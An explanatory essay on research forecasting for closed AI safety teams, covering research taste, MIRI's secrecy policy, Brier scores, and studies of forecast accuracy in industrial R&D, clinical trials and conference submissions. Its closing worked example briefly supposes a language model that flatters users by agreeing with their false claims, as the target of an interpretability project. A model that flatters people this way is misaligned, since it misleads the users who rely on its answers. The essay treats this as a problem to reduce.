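# How a research team without outside feedback can check its own judgment: forecasts, abandonment criteria and retrospectives

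## What research taste is and why a closed team gets little feedback on it

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to pick problems, approaches and experiments that are likely to yield useful results. A researcher also uses it to decide whether an odd result deserves another week, which of two experiments would tell rival explanations apart, and when to give up on a method. *Research Taste*, an entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes it as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, separates taste from technical skills like training models and programming well in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

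Researchers normally learn how good their taste is from other people, for example when reviewers reject a paper, a second laboratory fails to get the same result, or nobody takes up an idea. A team that keeps its results to itself gets very little of this feedback. Some AI safety researchers work this way because they worry about what others would do with their findings, so they depend largely on their own records to learn whether they choose well.

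### Three judgments inside taste

"This looks like a good project" can mean that the project will probably work, that it will be quick, or that success would matter. *The Heilmeier Catechism* from DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a separate question for each meaning. George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director, wrote the list of eight questions for researchers to answer about a proposed project. Three of them are why the proposer thinks the approach will succeed, how long the work will take, and who cares and what difference success would make.

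A team can combine these answers into a rough estimate of expected value per month by multiplying the probability of success by the value of success and dividing by the months of work. This ignores what the team learns from a failure, which can be a lot. Suppose a modest project has an 80% chance of success, takes two months and is worth 1 unit. It yields 0.8 × 1 / 2 = 0.4 units a month. An ambitious project with a 20% chance of success, a length of six months and a value of 20 units yields 0.2 × 20 / 6 ≈ 0.67, so the team should prefer it. But if the team has overrated the value by a factor of two, the figure drops to 0.33 and the preference reverses. Taking twice as long would also halve the figure, but the team will notice when six months turn into a year, while nothing forces it to notice that a result was worth 10 units rather than 20.

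Someone can be good at one of these judgments without being good at another. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and rank them by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate system then attempted all of them. The forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable group of cases. But Kanke found no evidence that the experiment a model ranked first was better than the one it had written down first. AI models made the forecasts and also judged what was valuable, so the result is little direct evidence about people. It does show why a team should record its forecasts separately from its judgments of what is worth pursuing.

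### Why the large choices teach slowly

Researchers acquire taste mostly through feedback, which comes much faster for some decisions than for others. Someone who designs a bad experiment usually finds out within days, while someone who picks a bad problem may need months. A direction, also called an agenda, is a line of work made up of several projects that rest on one central bet, and a team that commits to a bad one may need years to find out. A researcher who runs two experiments a week sees about a hundred outcomes a year. If the same researcher changes direction every two years, they see only five outcomes from those choices in a decade. Those five are also hard to interpret, since a direction can fail because its central bet was wrong, the team executed it badly, or the money ran out.

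Junior researchers can get around some of this by predicting what a mentor will advise, hearing the actual advice, and looking into the difference, which gives them feedback in an afternoon instead of a year. The people who choose a team's directions often have no such mentor, since nobody else has more experience of that particular agenda. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the usual progression at the company: new staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. So researchers get less feedback as they take on more responsibility. Senior researchers may also have well-founded confidence in their experiment design, built up over years, and can easily become just as confident in their choice of directions, with far less evidence to support it.

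### What a team gives up when it withholds results

A team may withhold a result because it could be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. In AI safety, the common worry is that a finding will help others build more powerful systems sooner. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* discusses this worry for research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, where understanding a network better can easily suggest ways to improve it. The post concludes that whether to publish depends on the particular work.

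In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then working mainly on the theory of AI alignment, made secrecy its default. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, the executive director, argued that nobody could tell years ahead which theoretical insight would speed up AI capabilities, and that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders. He also said that researchers reported thinking more freely in private. He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers and for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. Staff would also get fewer insights and less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. He hoped to offset some of the harm to recruiting but did not expect to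 offset the loss of feedback. He still thought the policy would speed up the research on balance.

Outside feedback comes through several channels, which bear on different judgments. Peer reviewers with no stake in the project read the methods and claims. Replication by another team shows whether a result holds outside the original laboratory's code and habits, which is evidence on whether the project worked. Citations are a slow and noisy sign of whether anyone found the result useful. Critics can challenge anything, including the choice of problem, and their criticism may be the hardest feedback for a closed team to replace. Some of the benefit comes before any outsider reads the work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that researchers who expect to publish put more effort into explaining their findings and making sure they are robust.

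Teams that publish may also get little outside checking, so an ideal open team is the wrong comparison for a closed one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 28%. The count also misses later checks, since a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it appears. If the pattern holds, publishing mostly gives other people the chance to check a result, and they often don't take it.

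Teams can also disclose part of their work. Navaie proposes four graded levels of disclosure, under which a team that withholds material would list what it withholds, explain why, give others a way to get access, and state when it will reconsider. A team could show a withheld result to two or three outsiders on these terms and get some criticism.

When MIRI announced its policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because it would produce data on its consequences. Outsiders get that data only if the closed team later reports how its private work went.

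### The feedback that remains inside

Even without publishing, a closed team can check its proofs, test its code and see how late its projects are. It therefore keeps most of its evidence on how long projects take and a fair part of its evidence on whether they work.

It isn't always clear whether an idea worked, though. MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense, and conceded that both outsiders and staff would have to judge progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. In work like this, the people who produce a result also decide whether it counts. Even numerical criteria leave room for judgment. On one source paper, Kanke found four sets of proposals that tested the same idea, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three sets had required a difference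 of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. A team's record of successes therefore depends partly on the thresholds it chose, and a closed team has no outsider to object that a threshold was low.

Colleagues are the other obvious source of feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often researchers agree about proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers to each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, other researchers shared the preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement with members of the other pair was still at chance overall, at 49%. It was 68% for judgments that a researcher now held with strong confidence, and about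 80% when that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text.

So a colleague's view on a close call carries little information, but a confident view, after discussion, that the difference is large carries more. However, Baig and colleagues measured agreement, not correctness, and they stress that research on the risks of future AI systems often has no ground truth to compare against. Agreement may be even weaker evidence of good taste inside a closed team, because the team may have selected its members for shared taste. MIRI, for example, wrote that it had once required new hires to be an extremely close fit on research taste and that it still looked for people who were fairly close.

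### The basic terms of forecasting

To learn from the evidence it does have, a team needs to know what it expected beforehand, in a form it can score. A forecast here is a probability for a stated outcome, such as "the method passes the test by 1 June". Good forecasts have both calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when outcomes happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the outcomes given a 70% probability happen. Forecasts discriminate well when they give higher probabilities to outcomes that happen than to outcomes that don't.

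The Brier score combines both in one number. Take each forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Ruth and Karim forecast the same ten projects, of which four succeed. Ruth gives every project a 40% chance of success. Karim gives four projects a 95% chance, and three of them succeed. Karim gives the other six a 5% chance, and one of them succeeds.

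| Projects | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Squared error, each | Karim's forecast | Squared error, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Success | 40% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | Success | 40% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| 1 | Failure | 40% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| 5 | Failure | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Mean of all 10 | | | 0.24 | | 0.18 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, but she knows only the base rate, so her forecasts don't help the team choose a project. Karim is overconfident in both directions, since his "95%" projects succeed 75% of the time and his "5%" projects 17% of the time, but he still scores better than Ruth. If the team can run only four projects, four of his "95%" projects would yield three successes on average, compared with 1.6 for four chosen at random.

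Had Karim said 75% and 17% instead, he would have scored 0.16, so his overconfidence added about 0.02 to his score. He can remove much of that by moving his numbers towards the middle once he has seen his record. Ruth has no comparable fix. But a single result could change the comparison. If one more of Karim's favourites had failed, he would have scored 0.27 and Ruth 0.22.

### The cycle of practices

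A team can test itself with a cycle of practices. For example, a team that wants to build a detector for lies told by language models might first forecast a 60% chance that by 1 June the detector will catch at least 80% of the lies in a test set that nobody has used for development. It records this in a forecast log, a dated record of probabilities that the team scores once it knows the outcomes.

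The team then writes an abandonment criterion (also called a kill criterion), a condition under which it commits to stopping, such as a detection rate below 60% on 1 June. It writes this before the work starts because people tend to put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in, which is called escalation of commitment.

At a milestone review, which is a scheduled meeting, the team compares the project with its forecasts and criteria and decides whether to continue, change or stop it. When the project ends, the team writes a retrospective (or postmortem), an account of what it expected, what happened and why the two differed. People who know an outcome tend to recall having expected it (hindsight bias), so the team relies on the dated forecasts in its log to establish what it predicted. Finally, the team revises the probabilities it gives to similar projects, its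 usual allowance for delay, or its choice of what to do next.

| Practice | Will it work? | How long will it take? | Would success matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast log | Tests it directly, given enough projects | Tests it directly | Only through dated stand-ins |
| Abandonment criterion | Fixes what will count as failure | Fixes the latest date | Can name events that would make the result useless |
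| Milestone review | Gives a provisional answer | Gives the earliest warning | Gives an occasion to ask again |
| Retrospective | Explains the misses | Explains the delays | Weighs it in full, but by opinion |

The last column is the weak one, because no date settles whether a result mattered. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* shows the problem in a formula. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) equates a paper's impact with all the citations it can expect to receive, year after year, with no final year:

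I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(p) the number in the second, and so on. Any actual count covers only a limited number of years, so it measures only part of the quantity. For a team that does not publish, the count is zero however good the work is.

Popularity is a doubtful measure of quality even for open research. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests how well AI models anticipate what a research community will work on next, warns that a closer match to the community's later work does not imply higher quality. A community can neglect a valuable direction for years.

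A closed team can use proxies that can be checked by a set date, such as whether another of its projects relies on the result within a year. MIRI was encouraged by something similar in 2018, when it found connections between strands of its research that had begun separately. But the same people choose the later projects, and they may build on a result because they already like it.

A better option is to split a claim of importance into its premises, since some of them will prove true or false by a certain date. Soares did part of this in the same announcement. He wrote that if deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would have to come from its direct applicability to deep-learning systems. A team can log one probability that deep learning will get that far within five years and another that its own results will apply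 to deep-learning systems by then.

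## How well researchers predict the outcomes of their own projects

A team should know how well researchers usually forecast their own work before it relies on its own probabilities, but few people have measured this. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had directly tested investigators' judgments about trials when they asked lead investigators to forecast their own trials for *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022). Most of the other evidence comes from industrial laboratories and machine learning conferences.

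Researchers in these studies usually overestimated their work's chance of success, and their predictions about dates were the least accurate. They were better at comparing pieces of their own work with each other. A team can use that difference, but the work in these studies was very different from a research agenda that runs for years.

### Industrial projects

*Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) uses the records of 144 completed projects from five company laboratories. Three laboratories belonged to chemical companies, one to an instrument company that worked for NASA and the US Department of Defense, and one to an equipment manufacturer that Mansfield and Brandenburg had already studied. The initial estimates came from forms that staff filled in when a project was first funded. The actual costs came from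 accounting records, and project leaders reported whether the project had succeeded.

Meadows and Marquis grouped one chemical laboratory's projects by the probability of technical success that staff had estimated at the start, then counted the successes in each group. They did the same for the probability of commercial success. Neither estimate usefully separated the more successful projects from the less successful ones. At the equipment manufacturer, Mansfield and Brandenburg had found that projects with higher estimates succeeded more often, but the relation was too weak for accurate predictions.

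This evidence is weaker than the total of 144 projects might suggest. Only these two laboratories estimated probabilities of success, and the check on commercial success used 20 projects. If those 20 projects were split into five groups of four, one more success would change a group's success rate by 25 percentage points. The study also covers only projects that managers had agreed to fund. If the managers had already turned down the proposals with low probabilities, the remaining projects would have varied less in their chances of success, making them harder to tell apart by their estimates.

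The cost estimates, which came from more laboratories, were also poor. In the laboratory with the most accurate forecasts of total cost, the estimates explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs, even after the best straight-line correction. In another, 38% of projects stayed within their estimate and a quarter cost more than 2.4 times their estimate. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, also described cost estimates as extremely inaccurate, based on the limited evidence of the time.

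Even a bad record of this kind is useful to a manager. Meadows and Marquis give the example of a new project with an estimated cost of $10,000. If a quarter of the laboratory's past projects cost more than 2.4 times their estimate, the manager can estimate a 25% chance that the new one will cost more than $24,000. This works only if the new project resembles the old ones.

Cost estimates tend to be less accurate for ambitious projects. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) compared early and late estimates of the production cost of 22 military aircraft and missiles. After adjustment for prices and the number of units, the estimates had grown on average by a factor of 1.2 for cargo and tanker aircraft, and by a factor of 4.1 or 6.4 for missiles, depending on the adjustment. Some of this growth was probably due to salesmanship, since contractors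 had a reason to quote low when the government covered their costs. But Marshall and Meckling also found that multiplying every estimate by a standard factor would leave substantial errors, because some projects overran far more than others.

Meadows and Marquis found a milder version of the same pattern. In one chemical laboratory, projects that its own staff suggested cost 2.2 times their estimates on average, compared with 1.27 times for projects that customers suggested. They attributed the difference to customers mostly asking for changes to existing products, while researchers propose harder problems.

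Balthasar, Boschi and Menke (1978) give a more favourable report from the Swiss drug company Sandoz. In *Calling the shots in R&D*, they claim that subjective probabilities allow a reliable estimate of potential success five to ten years ahead. This need not conflict with what Meadows and Marquis found, because forecasts can be well calibrated and still do little to separate the projects that succeed from those that fail. A company planning its future sales may care mainly about how many projects succeed, but a small research team has to choose between them.

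These are all first estimates, made when people know least about a project. *The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts* (Souder, 1969) reported that changes in repeated forecasts at the chemical company Monsanto could predict the success or failure of some types of project.

### Clinical trials

Clinical trials are a better test of forecasting than industrial projects, because investigators publicly register what they will measure, how many patients they need and when they expect to finish. Benjamin and colleagues searched the US trial registry every month from 2013 to 2017 for new trials that had not begun recruiting. They invited the lead investigators of 4,443 trials to take a survey, and 740 (16.7%) replied. Each respondent estimated the probability that the trial would find a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment on its main outcome, that it would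 recruit the planned number of patients, and that it would finish by the registered date.

After the trials finished, the researchers compared the investigators' Brier scores with those of a simple rule that forecasts the base rate for every trial. The base rates for trials in general were 48.3% for a positive result, 54.0% for full recruitment and 27.3% for finishing on time. The researchers also measured discrimination with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen trial in which the event happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen trial in which it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

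| Event | Trials | Mean forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score of the base rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Completion on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about results, recruitment and timing. Their forecasts of results were no more accurate than always saying 50%, and their forecasts of recruitment and timing were much less accurate than that. For recruitment, 56% of them gave a probability of 90% or more. Only about 14% of the trials that investigators thought more likely than not to finish on time did so.

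The forecasts of results contained more information than their Brier score suggests. Benjamin and colleagues report a calibration index, the part of the Brier score that comes from stated probabilities being too high or too low. Subtracting it gives roughly the score the investigators would have had if each probability had matched the actual success rate among trials given a similar probability. For positive results this is 0.25 − 0.064 ≈ 0.19. Forecasting 43.3%, the actual frequency, for every trial would have scored 0.25, so the investigators did know something about which trials would succeed.

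After the same correction, forecasts of the other two events score barely better than a constant forecast at the actual frequency. The corrected score for recruitment is 0.38 − 0.150 = 0.23, compared with 0.24 for the constant forecast. For timing it is 0.52 − 0.406 ≈ 0.11, compared with 0.12. So the forecasts of dates contained little information that a correction could recover. Even these scores overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because the correction uses the outcomes of the same trials it corrects.

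Each investigator forecast only one trial, so the AUC of 0.76 measures how well 104 people's forecasts sorted 104 trials, not how well any one investigator could sort their own projects. Some of the discrimination may also come from facts that an outsider could have looked up, such as whether the US drug regulator had already approved the treatment, as it had in 40% of these trials.

There are several reasons to treat the exact numbers with caution:

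- Five out of six investigators did not reply. Those who did had similar publication records to a sample of those who didn't, but may have differed in other ways.
- The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and nearly all the answers were multiples of five, which suggests that people did not think long about them. Some may also have wanted to sound confident.
- The criteria were strict. A trial that recruited 99 of 100 planned patients, or closed a day late, counted as a failure.
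- The benchmark for timing came only from trials that had finished, while the investigators' sample included trials still running past their date. This probably explains some of the difference between 27.3% and 13.4%.

Among the 104 trials with all three outcomes, the forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate. But these problems can't account for all of a gap of almost 60 percentage points on timing. Part of the optimism about success may come from selection, since people start the projects they rate most highly and those are more likely to be overrated.

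Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurologists in which investigators on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were, so investigators' attachment to their own trials may not explain their optimism. If a whole field overrates a treatment, a forecast from a colleague outside the project will have the same bias.

### Why forecasts of dates go wrong

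People often believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of it. In the first, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. Their average best guess was 33.9 days. The theses took an average of 55.5 days, about 1.6 times as long, leaving out four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had given.

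The interviewer also asked students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Fewer than half of them finished even by that date. The average pessimistic date was closer to the average finishing date, but a typical student's error was about as large as before (23.2 days compared with 22.6), because students whose first forecast was nearly right had now allowed too much time. Padding every estimate therefore removed much of the bias without making individual forecasts more accurate.

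In a later study, Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while they made their predictions. People mostly described how they would do the work and said little about how long similar work had taken them. When they did explain earlier delays, they tended to blame outside events specific to that occasion, which gave them no reason to expect another delay. In a further experiment, some participants had to connect their past experience with the new prediction, and their optimistic bias disappeared. Observers who predicted someone else's completion time relied more on that person's history and overestimated how long the person would take.

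This explanation fits research teams well. A researcher who planned three months for a project and took five will remember the broken cluster or the colleague who left, but won't plan for either in the next project. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, notes that researchers have found the same underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

The students' forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Forecasts about timing were nearly useless in the clinical trials, but they answered a different question. The students predicted how long they would take, while the trial investigators had already set a date and estimated how likely they were to meet it. An investigator who knows that a trial is large will register a later date,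 so knowing its size no longer helps to predict whether it will be late. A team can therefore have a good idea of which of its projects will take longest but very little idea of which will overrun.

### Conference papers

Scientists who predict whether a conference will accept their papers are forecasting the outcome of finished work, which should be easier. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors about the 9,034 papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. A few days after the deadline, they asked authors for the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers. They told authors in the question that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years.

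The median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, even though the question gave a base rate of 21%. The conference accepted 25.8%. An author who answered 21% for every paper would have had a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). Men averaged 0.40 and women 0.44. Authors senior enough for the conference to invite them to oversee other reviewers averaged 0.33, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, so experience with the reviewing process helped only a little.

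Rastogi and colleagues also plotted the acceptance rate against the predicted probability. The two matched quite well up to about 35%. Above that, the acceptance rate stopped rising, so papers whose authors predicted a 90% chance were no more likely to get in than papers whose authors predicted 50%. Fewer than 15% of the predictions were below 40%, so most were in the range where a higher prediction did not mean a higher chance of acceptance.

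The survey got responses for 26.7% of author-paper pairs. The papers in those responses had about the same acceptance rate as the rest, so it doesn't seem that only authors with weak papers replied. Authors may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, though the researchers promised that reviewers would not see them.

The same probabilities were more useful for comparing papers by one author. The researchers took pairs of papers by the same author where the conference had accepted one and rejected the other. The author had ranked the accepted paper higher in 66% of these pairs, and ordering the papers by the author's stated probabilities gave very similar results. This is probably because people use the scale differently. When one author says 80% and another says 60%, the difference may reflect only temperament, but an author who gives those probabilities to two of their own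 papers has compared them.

An agreement of 66% is modest, though nobody could have reached 100%. NeurIPS sent a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. When two co-authors had written the same two papers and both ranked them without ties, they chose opposite orders 32% of the time.

Authors ranked their papers by scientific contribution and estimated each paper's probability of acceptance. The rankings and probabilities were usually consistent, but in 7% of pairs, authors expected reviewers to prefer the paper they thought was worse. A team that records only the probability of a visible success would miss these cases.

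In a second survey, which had a much lower response rate (12.3%), about half of the responding authors said that their opinion of their own paper had changed after they read the reviews. More than 30% of those with rejected papers thought more highly of them than before. A team without outside feedback makes its next choices without reviews that could change its opinion of its work.

### What authors' rankings can predict

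Immediately after the 2023 submission deadline for ICML, another leading machine learning conference, researchers asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality, and 1,342 did so. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the rankings with the reviews. The conference accepted 37.8% of the papers ranked first and 26.1% of those ranked last.

The survey also asked authors for the probability that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked one. Their average answer was 36.6%, but this happened for 42.2% of them. They were overconfident in their rankings by about 6 percentage points, while the NeurIPS authors had overestimated their chances of acceptance by about 40. Although the conferences and questions differed, authors seem to allow for the noise in reviewing when they compare two papers but not when they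 think about one.

An author with two papers at ICML could use the group averages to forecast about 38% for the paper they rank higher and about 26% for the other, both well below what most authors would say. This would improve the Brier score by less than 0.01 compared with forecasting 32% for both. The ranking therefore helps a little, but most of the improvement for a typical author would come from using the base rate.

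The rankings look more useful for predicting citations. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024 for 1,527 of the ranked papers. Papers that authors had ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they had ranked last. The ratio was about the same among accepted papers (27.4 compared with 13.8) and rejected ones (12.4 compared with 6.4). Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author.

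Averages exaggerate the difference between typical papers, because a few papers receive most of the citations. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those ranked first and 6 for those ranked last. The most-cited paper in the study, with 979 citations, accounts for at least 3.5 of the 13.5 citations separating the two averages. Authors seem to have been fairly good at spotting which of their papers might become a big success, but only slightly good at ranking ordinary ones. Spotting potential successes matters more to a team that hopes for a few important results, but it is also harder to measure, since 22 papers is a small sample.

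Su and colleagues report that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Among accepted papers, those with the highest final reviewer score out of an author's submissions averaged 25.6 citations, and those with the lowest averaged 17.6. The gap between authors' own top and bottom choices was larger. Among rejected papers, the highest-scored and lowest-scored averaged almost the same number of citations (10.0 and 9.2).

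This comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers. Their scores largely decide which papers get in, so looking only within the accepted papers, or only within the rejected ones, removes much of the information the scores carry about citations. Accepted papers that authors had ranked first received 2.2 times as many citations as rejected ones, although acceptance itself also brings readers. The researchers also tested each gap separately. The gap for rankings was statistically significant and the gap for scores was not, but that alone doesn't establish that the gap for rankings is larger. One of the researchers, Weijie Su, had earlier proposed a way to correct reviewers' scores with authors' rankings, so a replication by another group would be useful.

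### Could authors have made their predictions come true?

Su and colleagues tested several ways that authors' promotion of their favorite papers could explain the extra citations, in which case the ranking would predict nothing about quality. The pattern remained after they removed self-citations. Authors had posted their top and bottom papers online only four days apart on average. In the first two months after the conference opened, papers ranked first were already ahead by more than a factor of two. Promotion at the conference could hardly have caused this early lead, since it usually takes months to write a paper that cites another.

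The last check doesn't rule out earlier promotion. More than a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline in January, and more than half before authors received their reviews. Authors had months to give talks about their top-ranked paper, improve its code or start follow-up work with other groups before the counting began in July. Some may also have ranked a paper first because people were already talking about it. The top-ranked papers had more than twice as many stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but promotion can raise star counts as easily as citation counts.

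Citations are an uncertain measure of a paper's value. Su and colleagues defend their use, arguing that AI papers can rarely be checked against a correct answer and that a widely cited paper has at least attracted scrutiny and proved useful to someone. Comparing papers by the same author removes some of the effect of reputation and field. But citation counts after 16 months favor work that others can use quickly. The safest reading is that authors can predict, somewhat better than chance, which of their finished papers other researchers will take up.

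### How far this applies to long-running safety research

The optimism about dates is the finding most likely to apply to a research team. Both students and trial investigators show it, and the explanation, that people plan from the details of the task and neglect their own history, doesn't depend on the subject. The size of the delay probably won't transfer, because a nearly finished thesis has little in common with a project to find a new way of monitoring an AI model. A team would do better to calculate its own typical ratio of actual to planned time. Marshall and Meckling's missile data suggest that ambitious projects will have overruns that are larger on average and more varied.

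Safety researchers probably overestimate their chances of success as well, but it's much harder to say by how much. Benjamin and colleagues could take each of their base rates, for recruitment and for timing, from more than 7,000 other trials. No comparable register exists for safety projects, and a small team may have only ten past projects of its own. Trial investigators also register a main outcome in advance. A safety team that decides for itself whether it has met a vague aim can be too optimistic about its results as well as its chances. It may call a weak result a success, and its forecasts will then look well calibrated.

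Incentives differ too. A private log gives researchers less reason to impress reviewers or funders, which may make the forecasts more honest. But project leaders inside a team still compete for staff and computing time. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* reports that a person's relation to a project and their rank in the organisation both help to explain the probability they give. The ICML authors ranked their papers knowing that the answers would not affect any decision, and only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it did. A professor might, for example, favour a student's paper to help the student find a job. A team that hands out resources according to its members' rankings should expect similar behaviour. It could also ask people who have no stake in a project, much as staff at the funder Open Philanthropy forecast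 the results of their grants, a practice that Prieto (2022) describes in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

A team most needs reliable rankings when it chooses its next project, but the evidence for rankings is weakest for ideas that nobody has tried. Authors at NeurIPS and ICML ranked finished papers, so they already knew what they had found. Kanke's experiment with AI models tested rankings of untried proposals and found no evidence that the top choice was any better. The trial investigators' forecasts of results are more encouraging, because they were made near the start and still had some discrimination. But the investigators often knew a good deal about the treatment already. A safety team that extends a method it has used before is in a similar position, and its sense of which extension will work probably deserves some weight. A team with an untested idea has much less prior knowledge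 to base a forecast on.

None of these studies covers a whole research direction. A direction can contain ten projects that all depend on the same bet, so the team's errors on them will tend to go the same way. Outside events can also change the value of the work over several years. Marshall and Meckling recalled that US planners ten years earlier had not foreseen the hydrogen warhead or what it would mean for ballistic missiles. The warhead greatly changed the value of the winged intercontinental missiles the country was then trying to develop. Better estimates of cost and completion dates would not have warned the planners of this change. A safety team faces the same risk if it spends four years on a method for one kind of AI system and developers then move to another.

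## How to keep and score a forecast log

The studies of trials, theses and conference papers show how far other people's forecasts tend to miss. A team that wants to know how far its own forecasts miss has to write them down and score them. Recording a forecast takes only a few minutes. It's harder to pick questions that matter, and to score the forecasts honestly months later when everyone has moved on to other work.

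### What to put in the log

A forecast belongs in the log if the answer would change a decision. For example, a team that would add a second researcher to a project with a 70% chance of success, but not to one with a 30% chance, should record its estimate of that chance. It needn't forecast whether the code will be tidy by March if nobody would act on the answer.

The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Its form prompts staff to find expectations or worries in their case for a grant that they could turn into forecasts. They seem to have written down far more expectations than worries. When a reader asked about optimism, Prieto, who analysed the forecasts, replied that only 2% of them were about something bad happening. A research team could ask for at least one forecast per project about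 a worry, such as a 30% chance that another group's method will make the result useless by December.

Every entry needs a claim, a calendar date, a probability and a rule for settling the claim. If an entry has no date, nobody can mark it false while the event may still happen. Open Philanthropy had 57 undated entries by March 2022.

The settling rule should also cover the case where nobody has made the measurement. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives an example. In January 2022 the charity evaluator gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a safe-water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. In April 2023 it had too little new data to update the estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast on time.

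### Turning one hope into four forecasts

Suppose an interpretability team hopes that "looking inside the model will help us understand why it flatters people". Nobody could score that. After some discussion, the team decides that it is looking for a pattern of internal activity that makes the model agree with users' false claims. If it finds the right pattern, suppressing it should make the model agree less often. The team can now write four forecasts:

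| Question | Claim | Date | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Suppressing the pattern lowers the rate of agreement with false claims by at least 10 percentage points | 1 June | 55% |
| Effect size | It lowers the rate by at least 30 points | 1 June | 20% |
| Date | The team has finished the test that settles the result | 1 March | 40% |
| Choice | At least six of the ten members would choose this project again over the alternative they turned down | 1 June | 65% |

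The rule for settling the forecasts of the result and the effect size specifies a test set of 500 false claims that nobody has used in development. It also requires that the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fall by no more than 2 points, because a team could easily stop a model from flattering people in a way that also made it worse at answering questions. If the team hasn't finished the test by 1 June, both forecasts count as false. The team settles the last forecast by secret ballot.

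The probability for the effect size can't be higher than the probability for the result, because any drop of 30 points is also a drop of 10. The four outcomes are therefore related, so the team learns less about its forecasting from them than it would from four unrelated outcomes.

Suppose the team finishes the test on 20 April and finds a drop of 14 points, and only four members would choose the project again. The result forecast is true and the other three are false. The squared errors are 0.20, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.42, giving a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than always saying 50%. The separate outcomes are more useful than the average. The idea worked, and a log with only the first forecast would have recorded a success, but the other three show that the effect was modest, the test was late, and most of the team now thinks the other project would have been a better choice.

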